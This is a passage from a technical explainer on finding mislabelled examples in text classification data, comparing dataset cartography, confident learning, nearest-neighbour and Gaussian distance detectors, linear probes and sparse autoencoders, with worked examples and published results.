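*Dataset cartography* records the probability of the given label after each epoch. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested it under the name Datamaps. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, developed it on text and calculate three numbers for each example, where E is the number of epochs and p_e is the probability of the given label after epoch e:

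confidence = (1/E) × Σ p_e

variability = √[(1/E) × Σ (p_e − confidence)²]

correctness = share of epochs in which the model predicts the given label

Here are three of the company's messages with invented probabilities:

| Message | p after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary complaint, correct label | 0.91, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 5/5 |
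| Missing kettle, correct label | 0.20, 0.30, 0.60, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 3/5 |
| Refund, wrong label | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10, 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0/5 |

Swayamdipta and colleagues call these three patterns "easy-to-learn", "ambiguous" and "hard-to-learn", and look for label errors in the last group. They tested this by changing 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense, and training a simple detector that used only confidence. The detector perfectly separated changed labels from unchanged ones in a balanced test, but they had chosen easy examples to change, which probably made the errors easier to find.

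They then ran the detector on the original labels. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of 500,000 sentence pairs in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. In the WinoGrande sample, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the others. In the SNLI sample, the figures were 76% and 4%. On SNLI examples with several annotators, confidence was low where the annotators disagreed.

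The methods need different things from the person running them:

| Method | What it reads | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | Probability of the given label | None for a test set, one model per fold for training data |
| Confident learning | Out-of-sample probabilities of all classes | Usually four models |
| Area under the margin | Logits after every epoch | Two runs of about half length |
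| Dataset cartography | Probability of the given label after every epoch | One run, saving the probabilities or a copy of the model (a *checkpoint*) after each epoch |

Someone who receives a finished model and its training data has none of these records, and would have to train again to get them.

### Hard examples and the cost of filtering

Hard examples are easy to mistake for errors, but they are often the ones that help a classifier most. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained models on all of WinoGrande and on different thirds of it, then tested them on a separately collected set of similar puzzles. Training on the third with the lowest confidence, which a filter for errors would target, gave 87.2% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for the full dataset, 85.6% for a random third and 83.9% for the third with the highest confidence.

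Aggressive filtering can do more damage than the label errors. Pleiss and colleagues tested a rival method, based on repeated cross-validation, on a 100-category image dataset with no added errors. It removed 27% of the images, and the classifier's test error rose from 33.0% without filtering to 38.2%. Their method removed 13%, and test error fell to 31.8%.

Correct labels in rare classes are especially likely to look wrong. In experiments on names in news text, Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT needed about 25 examples of a class before it predicted the class at all, and about 100 before its performance levelled off. If the company had only 15 messages about an unusual kind of complaint and gave them their own label, all 15 labels could look wrong.

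Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, tested how filtering training data affects performance on three Russian text datasets. The tasks are to classify forum posts by emotion, judge whether a sentence is acceptable Russian (RuCoLA), and decide whether one sentence follows from another (TERRa). They fine-tuned a Russian version of BERT on all the training data, then again without the examples that confident learning or dataset cartography flagged. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes.

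| Dataset and F1 with all data | Method | Removed | F1 after filtering | F1 after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, 0.9353 | Confident learning | 1,841 of 49,123 (3.7%) | 0.9320 | 0.9325 |
| | Cartography | 4,558 (9.3%) | 0.9260 | 0.9237 |
| RuCoLA, 0.6635 | Confident learning | 1,567 of 8,524 (18.4%) | 0.6262 | 0.6096 |
| | Cartography | 1,234 (14.5%) | 0.6438 | 0.6297 |
| TERRa, 0.6444 | Confident learning | 829 of 2,337 (35.5%) | 0.6578 | 0.5230 |
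| | Cartography | 256 (11.0%) | 0.6441 | 0.5851 |

Filtering improved the classifier in only one of the six cases. Confident learning did very slightly worse than random removal on the emotion data, although Shevchenko and Bruches conclude that targeted removal beat random removal on every dataset. Confident learning and cartography also needed similar amounts of training in their set-up, although they describe cartography as needing less computation. Confident learning trained four models for three epochs each on three-quarters of the data, equivalent to nine epochs on the full data, and cartography trained one model for ten epochs.

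Confident learning and cartography can flag rare classes disproportionately, as they did on RuCoLA. Most of its sentences are acceptable, but 1,289 of the 1,567 examples that confident learning flagged had the label "unacceptable", as did 1,160 of the 1,234 that cartography flagged. Some of those labels may well be wrong, since people disagree about what is acceptable. But removing the flagged examples also left the classifier with much less to learn from about the smaller class, and F1 fell with both methods.

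The gain on TERRa is hard to interpret. The test set has about 290 sentence pairs, so an increase of 0.013 means roughly four more correct answers. Each result also comes from a single training run. Shevchenko and Bruches didn't check any flagged examples by hand, so they can't say how many of the 829 labels were wrong. The predictions of a model that scores 0.64 on a two-class task will differ from many correct labels too.

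## Distances between hidden states

Another way to check a label is to compare it with the labels of similar examples. If the message "Third time asking. Where is my refund?" is labelled "not a complaint", but nearly all of the ten messages most like it are labelled "complaint", its label is probably wrong. Detectors that do this measure similarity between hidden states, so they first have to represent each message as a single vector.

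### From a message to a point

Most of these detectors use the last hidden layer, just before the classifier head, because a fine-tuned model separates the classes best there. The logits keep much less information, since a two-class model reduces 768 numbers to two. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) tested both on small photographs labelled by crowd workers. Comparing hidden states gave an F1 of 87 for finding wrong labels, while comparing the logits of a layer trained on the crowd workers' labels gave 83.

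Like a classifier, a detector needs one vector for the whole message, taken from the marker token, the last token or an average over all its tokens. Averaging can hide a short but decisive passage. If a 300-token message of thanks ends with a ten-token complaint, the complaint contributes only a thirtieth of the average, and the message's vector may lie close to those of ordinary thank-you notes.

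Many detectors then *normalise* the vector by dividing it by its length. The toy hidden state (1, −2, 0.5) has length 2.29 and becomes (0.44, −0.87, 0.22). The dot product of two normalised vectors is their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Without normalisation, a long vector can have a large dot product with another vector even when their directions are quite different.

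These methods rely on examples of the same true class lying close together. Zhu and colleagues call this property *label clusterability*, meaning that an example and its k nearest neighbours all belong to the same true class with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller δ means better features.

The company's data could break this assumption in several ways. Its "not a complaint" class includes thank-you notes, invoice questions and changes of address, which probably form separate groups. A message such as "Parcel came a day late, no worries" may lie among real complaints. A rare kind of complaint may have too few examples to form a group. *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of images, identifies the same three weaknesses: several clusters in one class, overlap between classes and unequal class sizes.

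### A vote of the nearest neighbours

The simplest detector has three steps:

1. Find the k examples whose hidden states are most similar to this one.
2. Calculate the share of them that have a different label:

   suspicion = 1 − (neighbours with the same label) / k

3. Flag the example if the most common label among its neighbours differs from its own.

If eight of the refund message's ten neighbours are labelled "complaint", its suspicion score is 0.8 and the detector flags it. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) traces this idea to a 1972 rule by Wilson for cleaning datasets.

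The choice of k involves a trade-off, which Zhu and colleagues express as a lower bound for two classes:

P(vote is correct) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(most of the k + 1 labels are correct)

The k + 1 labels belong to the example and its k neighbours. If 40% of labels are wrong at random, more than half of six labels are correct 54% of the time, and more than half of 21 labels are correct 83% of the time, so a larger vote is more reliable. But a wider neighbourhood is also more likely to include other classes. If δ is 0.2 with five neighbours, using twenty improves the bound only if δ stays below 0.47.

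Only 5% of the company's labels are wrong, so scattered errors hardly affect the vote. If ten neighbours share the same true class, a wrong majority would occur about six times in a million. Rare classes are a bigger problem. A class with 15 messages can supply at most 14 neighbours, so it will usually lose a vote among 50 neighbours even if every label is correct. Fang and colleagues set k to the square root of the number of examples with the same label, which would be about 4 for that class and 88 for the 7,700 messages labelled "not a complaint".

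The vote can also fail when labelling errors are systematic. In the earlier example, 450 of the 500 complaints phrased as questions had the wrong label. If the encoder (the model that supplies the hidden states) groups messages by phrasing, these 500 will be close together and about nine in ten of their neighbours will have the wrong label. The vote will then flag the 50 correct labels and pass the 450 errors. If the encoder instead groups messages by dissatisfaction, the 500 will be mixed with the other 1,500 complaints. Only about 23% of their neighbours will then have the wrong label, and the vote will catch the errors.

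Zhu and colleagues tested the vote on photographs, using ten neighbours. All the detectors used the same encoder, which was trained without the labels. On a ten-category dataset labelled by crowd workers, the vote scored an F1 of 87 and confident learning scored 70. On a 100-category dataset, the scores were 76 and 68. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) questioned whether such results came from the method or the strong encoder. The shared encoder partly addresses this, but Zhu and colleagues also repeated their detection 21 times on randomly altered copies of each photograph, an advantage the other detectors didn't have.

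*Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) took test examples that a natural language inference model got wrong and looked up the training examples with the most similar hidden states. These training examples were often mislabelled. The search also exposed spurious cues, so a reviewer has to read the retrieved examples to tell which problem caused the mistake.

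### Similarity to the labelled class

A detector can also compare an example with whole classes. Li and colleagues include such a score among their baselines:

margin = similarity to the mean of the labelled class − highest similarity to the mean of any other class

If the refund message has a cosine similarity of 0.46 with the average "not a complaint" message and 0.81 with the average complaint, its margin is 0.46 − 0.81 = −0.35 and its label is suspect. The calculation leaves the message out of its own class mean so that the message isn't partly compared with itself.

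Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, looked for this pattern in text. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews from IMDB with 10% of the labels changed. Mislabelled reviews were often more similar to reviews of their true class than to reviews of the class on their label. Their detector doesn't use class means, however. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the suspect training data and keep the checkpoint that does best on validation data.
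2. Take 1,000 labelled examples from the validation data as a reference set.
3. For each training example, find the k reference examples with the most similar final hidden states.
4. Score the example by the share of those k that have its label. The lowest scores are the most suspicious.
5. Remove the most suspicious examples, or give each one its neighbours' most common label if that label has a large enough share (0.8 in their experiments).

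The paper describes adding errors only to the training data, so the reference labels were apparently correct. A company would have to check its own reference labels before using this method.

Dang and colleagues injected three kinds of label errors into IMDB and Snippets, a set of web search results in eight topics. The errors were random, class-to-class (mislabelled examples from each class all get the same wrong label) or clustered (examples that lie close together are mislabelled, as a deliberate attack might do). The researchers removed or relabelled the 20% of examples that each method ranked most suspicious, then retrained BERT. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Ranking by the probability of the given label gives the same order as ranking by loss.

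| Dataset and errors | No cleaning | Removed by similarity | Relabelled by similarity | Removed by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets, random | 88.6 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 86.1 |
| Snippets, class-to-class | 82.5 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 87.4 |
| Snippets, clustered | 79.4 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 78.0 |
| IMDB, random | 89.9 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 91.0 |
| IMDB, class-to-class | 89.4 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| IMDB, clustered | 86.0 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 86.7 |

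Removing examples by cosine similarity improved accuracy in all six cases, by 0.8 to 2.5 points, while relabelling made the classifier worse in three. Ranking by loss did better than cosine similarity on class-to-class errors in Snippets and worse on clustered errors. Small differences are weak evidence here. IMDB has only two classes, so its random and class-to-class errors should be nearly the same, but accuracy without cleaning differs by 0.6 points between them.

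Dang and colleagues also found more errors with cosine similarity than with the plain dot product. They suggest this is because mislabelled examples had shorter vectors, so normalising brought them closer to the examples they resembled.

Their mathematical argument for the method is less convincing. They show that, in a well-trained model with N classes, the gradients of two examples with the same label have a dot product about N − 1 times as large as those of two examples with different labels. But this calculation uses the labels the model has learned. If the model has learned the wrong label for the refund message, then by this argument the message would be closer to the "not a complaint" class, which is the opposite of what the method requires to detect the error.

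### A Gaussian for each class

A vote and a class mean both ignore how widely a class spreads. One way to include this is to describe each class with a Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions. It has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records the spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a point x is from the mean, relative to that spread:

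d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The squared Mahalanobis distance equals the ordinary squared distance when the class has variance 1 in every direction and the directions are uncorrelated. If the class instead has a standard deviation of 3 in one direction, a gap of 6 in that direction counts as a gap of 2.

When two classes have the same covariance, the log of the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how well the two classes explain a point, is half the difference between the squared distances:

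log-likelihood ratio = ½ × (d² to the labelled class − d² to the other class)

Say the company's "not a complaint" messages centre on (0, 0) and its complaints on (4, 0), both with unit variance. Here are three messages labelled "not a complaint":

| Position | d² to "not a complaint" | d² to "complaint" | Log-likelihood ratio | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 0) | 12.25 | 0.25 | 6 | Label suspect |
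| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 12.25 | −6 | Label fits |
| (2, 6) | 40 | 40 | 0 | Label undecided, input unfamiliar |

The first could be the refund message. Its position is about 403 (e⁶) times as likely for a complaint as for a message that isn't one. To get the probability that the label is wrong, the company also needs to know how common errors are. If 5% of "not a complaint" labels are wrong, the odds that this one is wrong start at 1 to 19 and rise to about 21 to 1, a probability of 95%.

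The third message, perhaps the one in German, is equally far from both classes, so the ratio gives no reason to suspect its label. But only about two in a billion messages from either class would lie that far from the class mean. The distance to the nearest class is therefore a common score for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, as in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026).

Even a perfect Gaussian model makes mistakes when the classes overlap. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) links the error rate of the best possible classifier to the Mahalanobis distance between the class means, which is 4 here. If the company's 500 errors are random and it flags every label with a likelihood ratio above 2 in favour of the other class, it will catch about 483 of them. It will also flag about 141 of the 9,500 correct labels, for a precision of 77%.

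### Adaptive Label Error Detection on medical images

Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, built a full detector from this idea, ALED, for two-class problems. They tested it only on medical images, but most of its steps would work on hidden states from a language model:

1. Take the features just before the classifier and average them over the positions in the image, much as one would average over the tokens in a text.
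2. Reduce each image to a few numbers, two by default. One is its position along the line between the two class means, and any others are positions along random directions.
3. Fit a Gaussian to each labelled class, estimating its mean and covariance from the most tightly packed points so that a minority of wrong labels has little effect.
4. Calculate how likely each image is under both Gaussians. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with new random directions and average the likelihoods.
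5. Flag the label if the likelihood under the other class, divided by the likelihood under the labelled class, is above 2.

Chaudhry and colleagues changed 5% of the labels at random in four datasets and fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ordinary photographs. They compared ALED with confident learning and with a version of confident learning that gets its probabilities from nearest neighbours. These are the results with one of the two networks, DenseNet, as recall / precision in per cent:

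| Images | Confident learning | Confident learning with neighbours | ALED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 42 / 94 | 53 / 80 | 85 / 84 |
| Breast | 0 / 0 | 3 / 13 | 7 / 29 |
| Retina | 14 / 26 | 23 / 32 | 47 / 32 |
| Blood cells | 29 / 100 | 38 / 92 | 91 / 96 |

ALED found far more errors, though no method worked on the breast images, which had only 546 training examples and so about 27 errors. Much of ALED's advantage came from the cut-off for flagging an image. Confident learning often ranked the images about as well, judging by the area under the precision-recall curve, but flagged too few of them. ALED was less sensitive to its cut-off. On the pneumonia images, raising it from 1 to 50 lowered recall only from 88% to 84% and raised precision from 83% to 87%.

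The Gaussian model fitted less well with networks trained from scratch. ALED's precision on the pneumonia images fell to 57%, compared with 96% for confident learning, but ALED still had higher recall (90% compared with 67%).

Removing the examples ALED flagged also improved the classifier. With 10% of the pneumonia labels wrong, it cut test errors by 33.8%, compared with 13.5% for confident learning with neighbours and 6.2% for ordinary confident learning. These figures are averages over fifty runs, but they come from one dataset with random label errors. A class such as "not a complaint", which contains several separate groups of messages, would be a harder test because a single Gaussian could be centred where there are no messages.

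### When the encoder has seen the wrong labels

Fine-tuning moves hidden states towards the class they are labelled with. If the model memorises the refund message's wrong label, the message's hidden state might move from (3.5, 0) to (0.5, 0). The squared distances then swap, the log-likelihood ratio changes from 6 to −6, and the wrong label appears to fit. The neighbour vote also fails because the message is now surrounded by "not a complaint" messages. Li and colleagues found that such signals largely disappear once a model has fitted its wrong labels.

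Chaudhry and colleagues note that earlier layers are less prone to this but hold less developed features, so the choice of layer is a compromise. They used the last hidden layer. Like Dang and colleagues, they kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, which probably limited memorisation.

An outside encoder that has never seen the labels can't have memorised them, but it may not separate the classes. Dang and colleagues compared their fine-tuned BERT with Llama models that had no training on either task. The figures below are for cosine similarity with 10% of the labels wrong. They show roughly what percentage of the most suspicious examples were mislabelled, so guessing would give 10.

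| Dataset and encoder | Random errors | Class-to-class errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets, fine-tuned BERT | 89.2 | 90.5 | 64.0 |
| Snippets, untuned Llama (8 billion weights) | 61.9 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| IMDB, fine-tuned BERT | 73.2 | 73.0 | 63.2 |
| IMDB, untuned Llama (8 billion weights) | 29.5 | 29.0 | 31.7 |

Llama matched BERT only on clustered errors in Snippets, where BERT lost most of its advantage. Search results about health and sport use different words, so an untuned model can probably tell them apart. Positive and negative film reviews share much of their vocabulary, and telling complaints from other customer messages may be more like telling those reviews apart.

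Image studies show how much the encoder matters. Zhu and colleagues tried several on the same ten-category photographs. With the best outside encoder, 64% of photographs had only neighbours of their own class, and the F1 for finding crowd workers' errors was 87. With an encoder trained on a different photograph collection, the figures were 19% and 60. F1 can be much higher than the first percentage because the vote needs only a majority of neighbours to match. *Noisy Ostracods* (2024) reports a complete failure on images of tiny crustaceans. As the number of neighbours grew, the vote's accuracy levelled off at 31%, which is what always naming the most common species would achieve.

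A little training on the suspect labels may be the best compromise. Zhu and colleagues filtered a million clothing photographs with noisy labels, then trained a classifier on the rest. Its accuracy was 70.3% without filtering, 72.4% when an outside encoder chose what to remove, and 73.6% when that encoder was first trained for one epoch on the noisy labels. The company could also reuse the folds from confident learning, fine-tuning an encoder on three-quarters of its messages and using it to compute hidden states for the remaining quarter. The encoder would then have learned the task without seeing the labels it is checking, although systematic mistakes could still distort its results, as they do with held-out loss.

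## Probes and sparse autoencoders that disagree with the label

Comparing a message with its neighbours uses every number in its hidden state, including those unrelated to complaints. A probe learns from the labels which numbers matter. The language model stays frozen while the probe trains, so its hidden states can't change to fit the wrong labels as they do in fine-tuning.

### Training a probe

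The usual probe is a logistic regression. It scores a hidden state h much as the classifier head does, but for two classes it needs only one set of weights, w, and a constant, b:

p(complaint) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

If w is the difference between the toy head's weights for "complaint" and "not a complaint", (1.2, −0.5, 1.6), and b = 0, the toy hidden state (1, −2, 0.5) gets the same probability as before, 0.953.

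*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a typical procedure, there used to predict whether a model's worked solution to a maths problem is wrong:

1. Run each text through the frozen model and save the last token's hidden state at every candidate layer.
2. Rescale each number in the hidden state to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the texts.
3. Find the w and b that minimise the average cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights, ‖w‖² / (2C), with C = 0.1.
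4. Keep the layer with the highest AUC in five-fold cross-validation.

The probe uses a single direction, w, for all 10,000 of the company's messages. Changing w to fit the refund message's wrong label would raise the loss on many similar messages with correct labels. The probe therefore tends to give the refund message a high probability of "complaint" whatever its label.

This protection disappears when there are too few examples. A probe with d weights and a constant can fit any set of labels on d + 1 examples, barring coincidences such as duplicates. The limit is 769 examples for BERT and 3,585 for Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. The penalty on large weights makes such a fit less likely, and scoring each message with a probe trained on other folds ensures that the probe hasn't memorised that message's label.

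A disagreement can also mean that the probe is wrong. If e is the share of wrong labels, a is the probe's accuracy against the true labels, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, then for two classes

precision = (e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × (1 − a))

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a probe that is 90% accurate disagrees with 1,400 of the company's labels, of which 450 are errors, a precision of 32%. A probe that is 98% accurate disagrees with 680, of which 490 are errors, a precision of 72%. Reviewers can find a higher share of errors by starting with the disagreements where the probe is most confident. These figures assume that the probe's mistakes are independent of the label errors. Systematic label errors break that assumption, because a probe trained on them learns the same mistake.

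### Rewriting a hidden state as a few features

A high score from a probe doesn't explain what is suspicious about a message. The individual numbers in a hidden state don't help much either, because each usually responds to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites the hidden state as a small number of features, ideally with one concept each. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a common version for a hidden state x:

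z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The *encoder*, W_enc, gives every feature, or *latent*, a score. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The *decoder*, W_dec, has one direction per latent and adds up the directions of the active latents, weighted by their scores, to get x̂. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to the original hidden state. Some SAEs replace TopK with a penalty in the loss, λ times the sum of the latents' scores, which reduces the number of active latents.

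Here is a toy autoencoder with four latents, K = 2 and no constants, applied to the same hidden state. For simplicity, its encoder and decoder share directions, and the names are invented.

| Latent | Direction | Score | After the sparsity step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated chasing | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Money owed | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Polite request | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
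| Praise | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2.2 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) and 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) to get (1.32, −1.76, 0.5). The squared error against (1, −2, 0.5) is 0.16. A real SAE is much wider. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) expand the 768 numbers of a BERT hidden state into 6,144 latents, with at most eight active for any one token.

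The company's labels are used only after the autoencoder is trained. Suppose the "repeated chasing" latent is active on 400 messages, 380 of which are labelled "complaint". A reviewer can read the other 20, including the refund message, already knowing which pattern made them suspect.

To find out what a latent represents, researchers usually show a language model some texts on which the latent is strongly active and some on which it isn't, and ask the model to describe the difference. They check the description by asking a model to predict from it alone where the latent will be active. Passing this check is limited evidence that the latent reflects something learned by the model it came from. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, the descriptions score about as well when the autoencoder comes from an untrained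 language model with random weights.

### A test on 113 datasets

A sparse autoencoder that isolates the right concepts should improve probes, especially when examples are few or labels are bad, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents is less likely to fit noise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 two-class text datasets, with tasks such as recognising basketball players' names, front-page headlines and happy tweets.

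They ran every text through Gemma-2-9B and took the last token's hidden state at layer 20, where ordinary probes worked best. They trained five kinds of baseline on these hidden states: logistic regression, logistic regression on the few directions in which the data vary most, a nearest-neighbour classifier, an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network. To build the SAE probes, they

1. encoded each hidden state with a ready-made autoencoder that had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents;
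2. calculated the difference between each latent's average values in the two classes, and kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences;
3. trained a logistic regression on those latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared two toolkits, or "quivers", of methods that a practitioner might have, one with the five baselines and one with the SAE probes added. For each dataset, they picked the method in each quiver with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. Trying many variants and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have made the SAE probes look better than they were.

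With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or varied the share of one class between 5% and 95%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they repeated the main tests on another language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

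The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Validation labels would have been corrupted too, so they didn't use the toolkit and instead compared logistic regression directly with one 128-latent SAE probe, which was no better on average. The test didn't cover systematic errors.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It took each latent's highest value across the whole text rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the highest values on 60 of their datasets, the SAE probes' win rate against last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baselines use all the tokens too, through a learned weighted average, and the win rate fell to 8.7%.

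Peng and colleagues attribute these results to the autoencoder's imperfect copy of a hidden state, which leaves the latents with less information about the class than the original numbers. A noisy benchmark is a less likely explanation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six ways of scoring autoencoders and found the 113-dataset test the most reliable, with scores varying by about 0.2% between repeated runs, although it was still poor at distinguishing autoencoders of similar design.

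### Disputed grammar labels

One of the 113 datasets is CoLA, a collection of 10,657 English sentences from linguistics publications, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the million latents in the largest autoencoder was active mainly on ungrammatical text. This latent alone separated CoLA's two classes with an AUC of 0.76. It was strongly active on some sentences labelled acceptable, such as "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco", which suggested that those labels were wrong.

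To check, they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B to judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences and treated the majority vote as the correct label. The vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. They then trained a logistic regression and a 128-latent SAE probe on the original labels and compared both with the single latent on held-out sentences, scoring all three against the votes. On the disputed sentences, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by the SAE probe. The logistic regression was much less accurate than either.

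The three classifiers and CoLA's own labels were all about equally accurate over the held-out sentences, which limits how useful the latent is as a detector. CoLA's labels match the votes on about 750 of 1,000 sentences. If the latent contradicts CoLA on 150 of the 250 disputed sentences, it must also contradict CoLA on 150 of the 750 undisputed ones to end up with the same accuracy. So about half of the labels it contradicts are errors according to the votes, compared with a quarter if sentences were picked at random. The same calculation gives about half for the logistic regression, though it found fewer of the disputed labels than the latent did.

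The logistic regression also found similar errors without an autoencoder. The sentences labelled acceptable that it most confidently classified as unacceptable included "Susan hopes herself to sleep" and the same sentence about tobacco.

### Are the models' votes a fair reference?

CoLA's labels are mostly the judgements of the linguists who published the sentences. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, tested the labels by asking five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers, to judge 200 sentences. The students' majority judgement differed from the label for 13% of the sentences. Warstadt and colleagues estimated that scanning errors, such as a lost mark of unacceptability, affect 1% to 2% of sentences. They attributed the other disagreements to missing context or dialect differences, which makes them label variation rather than label errors.

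If the 13% also holds for the 1,000 sentences that the models judged, then for at least 12% of those sentences, the models rejected CoLA's label but a majority of the students would support it. That is about half of the supposed errors.

Some of the latent's top examples are doubtful too. "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" moves the verb phrase to the front for emphasis, which is literary but grammatical. "I don't remember what all I said?" uses "what all", which is ordinary speech in parts of the United States. Its question mark is wrong, but CoLA's labels aren't about punctuation.

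The models' votes also changed with the wording of the prompt. In the first version of the experiment, the prompt told them to accept a sentence only if its punctuation was also correct. CoLA leaves out sentences that break only rules taught in school, such as the one against ending a sentence with a preposition, so a model that applies such rules is doing a different task.

*Explain-then-Process* (2025) notes that language models that write fluently often struggle when asked directly whether a sentence is grammatical. They tend to paraphrase the sentence first and lose the feature that makes it wrong. The three votes also aren't independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. The latent comes from a language model too, so its agreement with the votes may partly reflect an idea of grammar that language models share.

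### Choosing the latent after looking

Kantamneni and colleagues reported this latent because its disagreements with CoLA looked right to them. The average result might have been much less impressive if they had picked a latent on each of the 113 datasets by a fixed rule and had human experts check its disagreements with the labels. The researchers had already chosen both the dataset and the latent because they looked promising, so the comparison on held-out sentences doesn't remove this selection bias.

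Choosing a latent by a fixed rule can favour one that reproduces the labelling errors if the rule relies on the suspect labels. In the earlier example of systematic errors, 450 of the 500 complaints phrased as questions have the wrong label, as do 50 messages that aren't complaints. A latent active on exactly the real complaints would match 95% of the labels, and all 500 mismatches would be labelling errors. A latent active on exactly the complaints that aren't phrased as questions would match 99%. A search for the latent that best fits the labels would pick the second one, which mismatches only 100 labels, half of which are correct. A wider autoencoder is more likely to contain such a latent.

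### A full stop that gives the answer away

The task in another of the datasets is to tell text written by people from text written by ChatGPT. One latent did this with an AUC of 0.82. Its automatic description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but it was mainly active on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the final token of each text and found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

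The labels were correct in this case, but the data contained a spurious cue, like the archive codes on the scanned pages. A classifier that relied on this cue would misclassify a ChatGPT text with its last character missing.

The researchers found the same cue with logistic regression. When they ran the trained classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, punctuation received the highest scores. Probes don't come with descriptions of what they detect, but listing the tokens that a probe scores highest can show what it has learned.

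On three tasks that sort news articles by topic, a single latent reached an AUC of about 0.99. Its description mentioned mathematical and programming notation, but Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it tracked text length. Another latent identified places in Italy almost perfectly, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". It is therefore safer for reviewers to read the texts that activate a latent before trusting its description.

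### Latents as a guide for reviewers

Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool, SAEfarer, that groups a classifier's disagreements with the labels by concept. For each latent, it collects the texts in which the latent is active on at least one token, and tabulates the classifier's predictions against the labels. A user can then rank the latents, for example by the share of their texts labelled "Sci/Tech" but predicted "Business". The top latents show the kinds of article for which predictions and labels differ.

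Five PhD students who study how to interpret models spent half an hour each exploring a news classifier with SAEfarer. They generally liked the rankings. Some found latents with high error rates whose snippets made the classifier's confusion look reasonable, but they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. The tool displayed only a few tokens around the point of highest activation, and the evidence was elsewhere in the article. Displaying the whole article would solve this problem. A pilot with five users and no known label errors can't establish whether the tool helps people find wrong labels.

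The company's reviewers would face the same difficulty. The snippet "where is my refund?" could come from an angry customer or one who has only lost a link, and the reviewers would need the words "third time asking" to settle the label.

### Recent tests of accuracy

In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) compared trained latents with "raw coordinates", the values in the final hidden state after a rotation that aligns them with the output layer. They tested 18 combinations of three small language models, three text datasets and two levels of sparsity. For each combination, they used 600 texts to choose the one latent and the one coordinate that best recognised each class, then scored them on 1,200 other texts. The raw coordinates had a higher AUC in all 18, by between 0.0002 and 0.1838.

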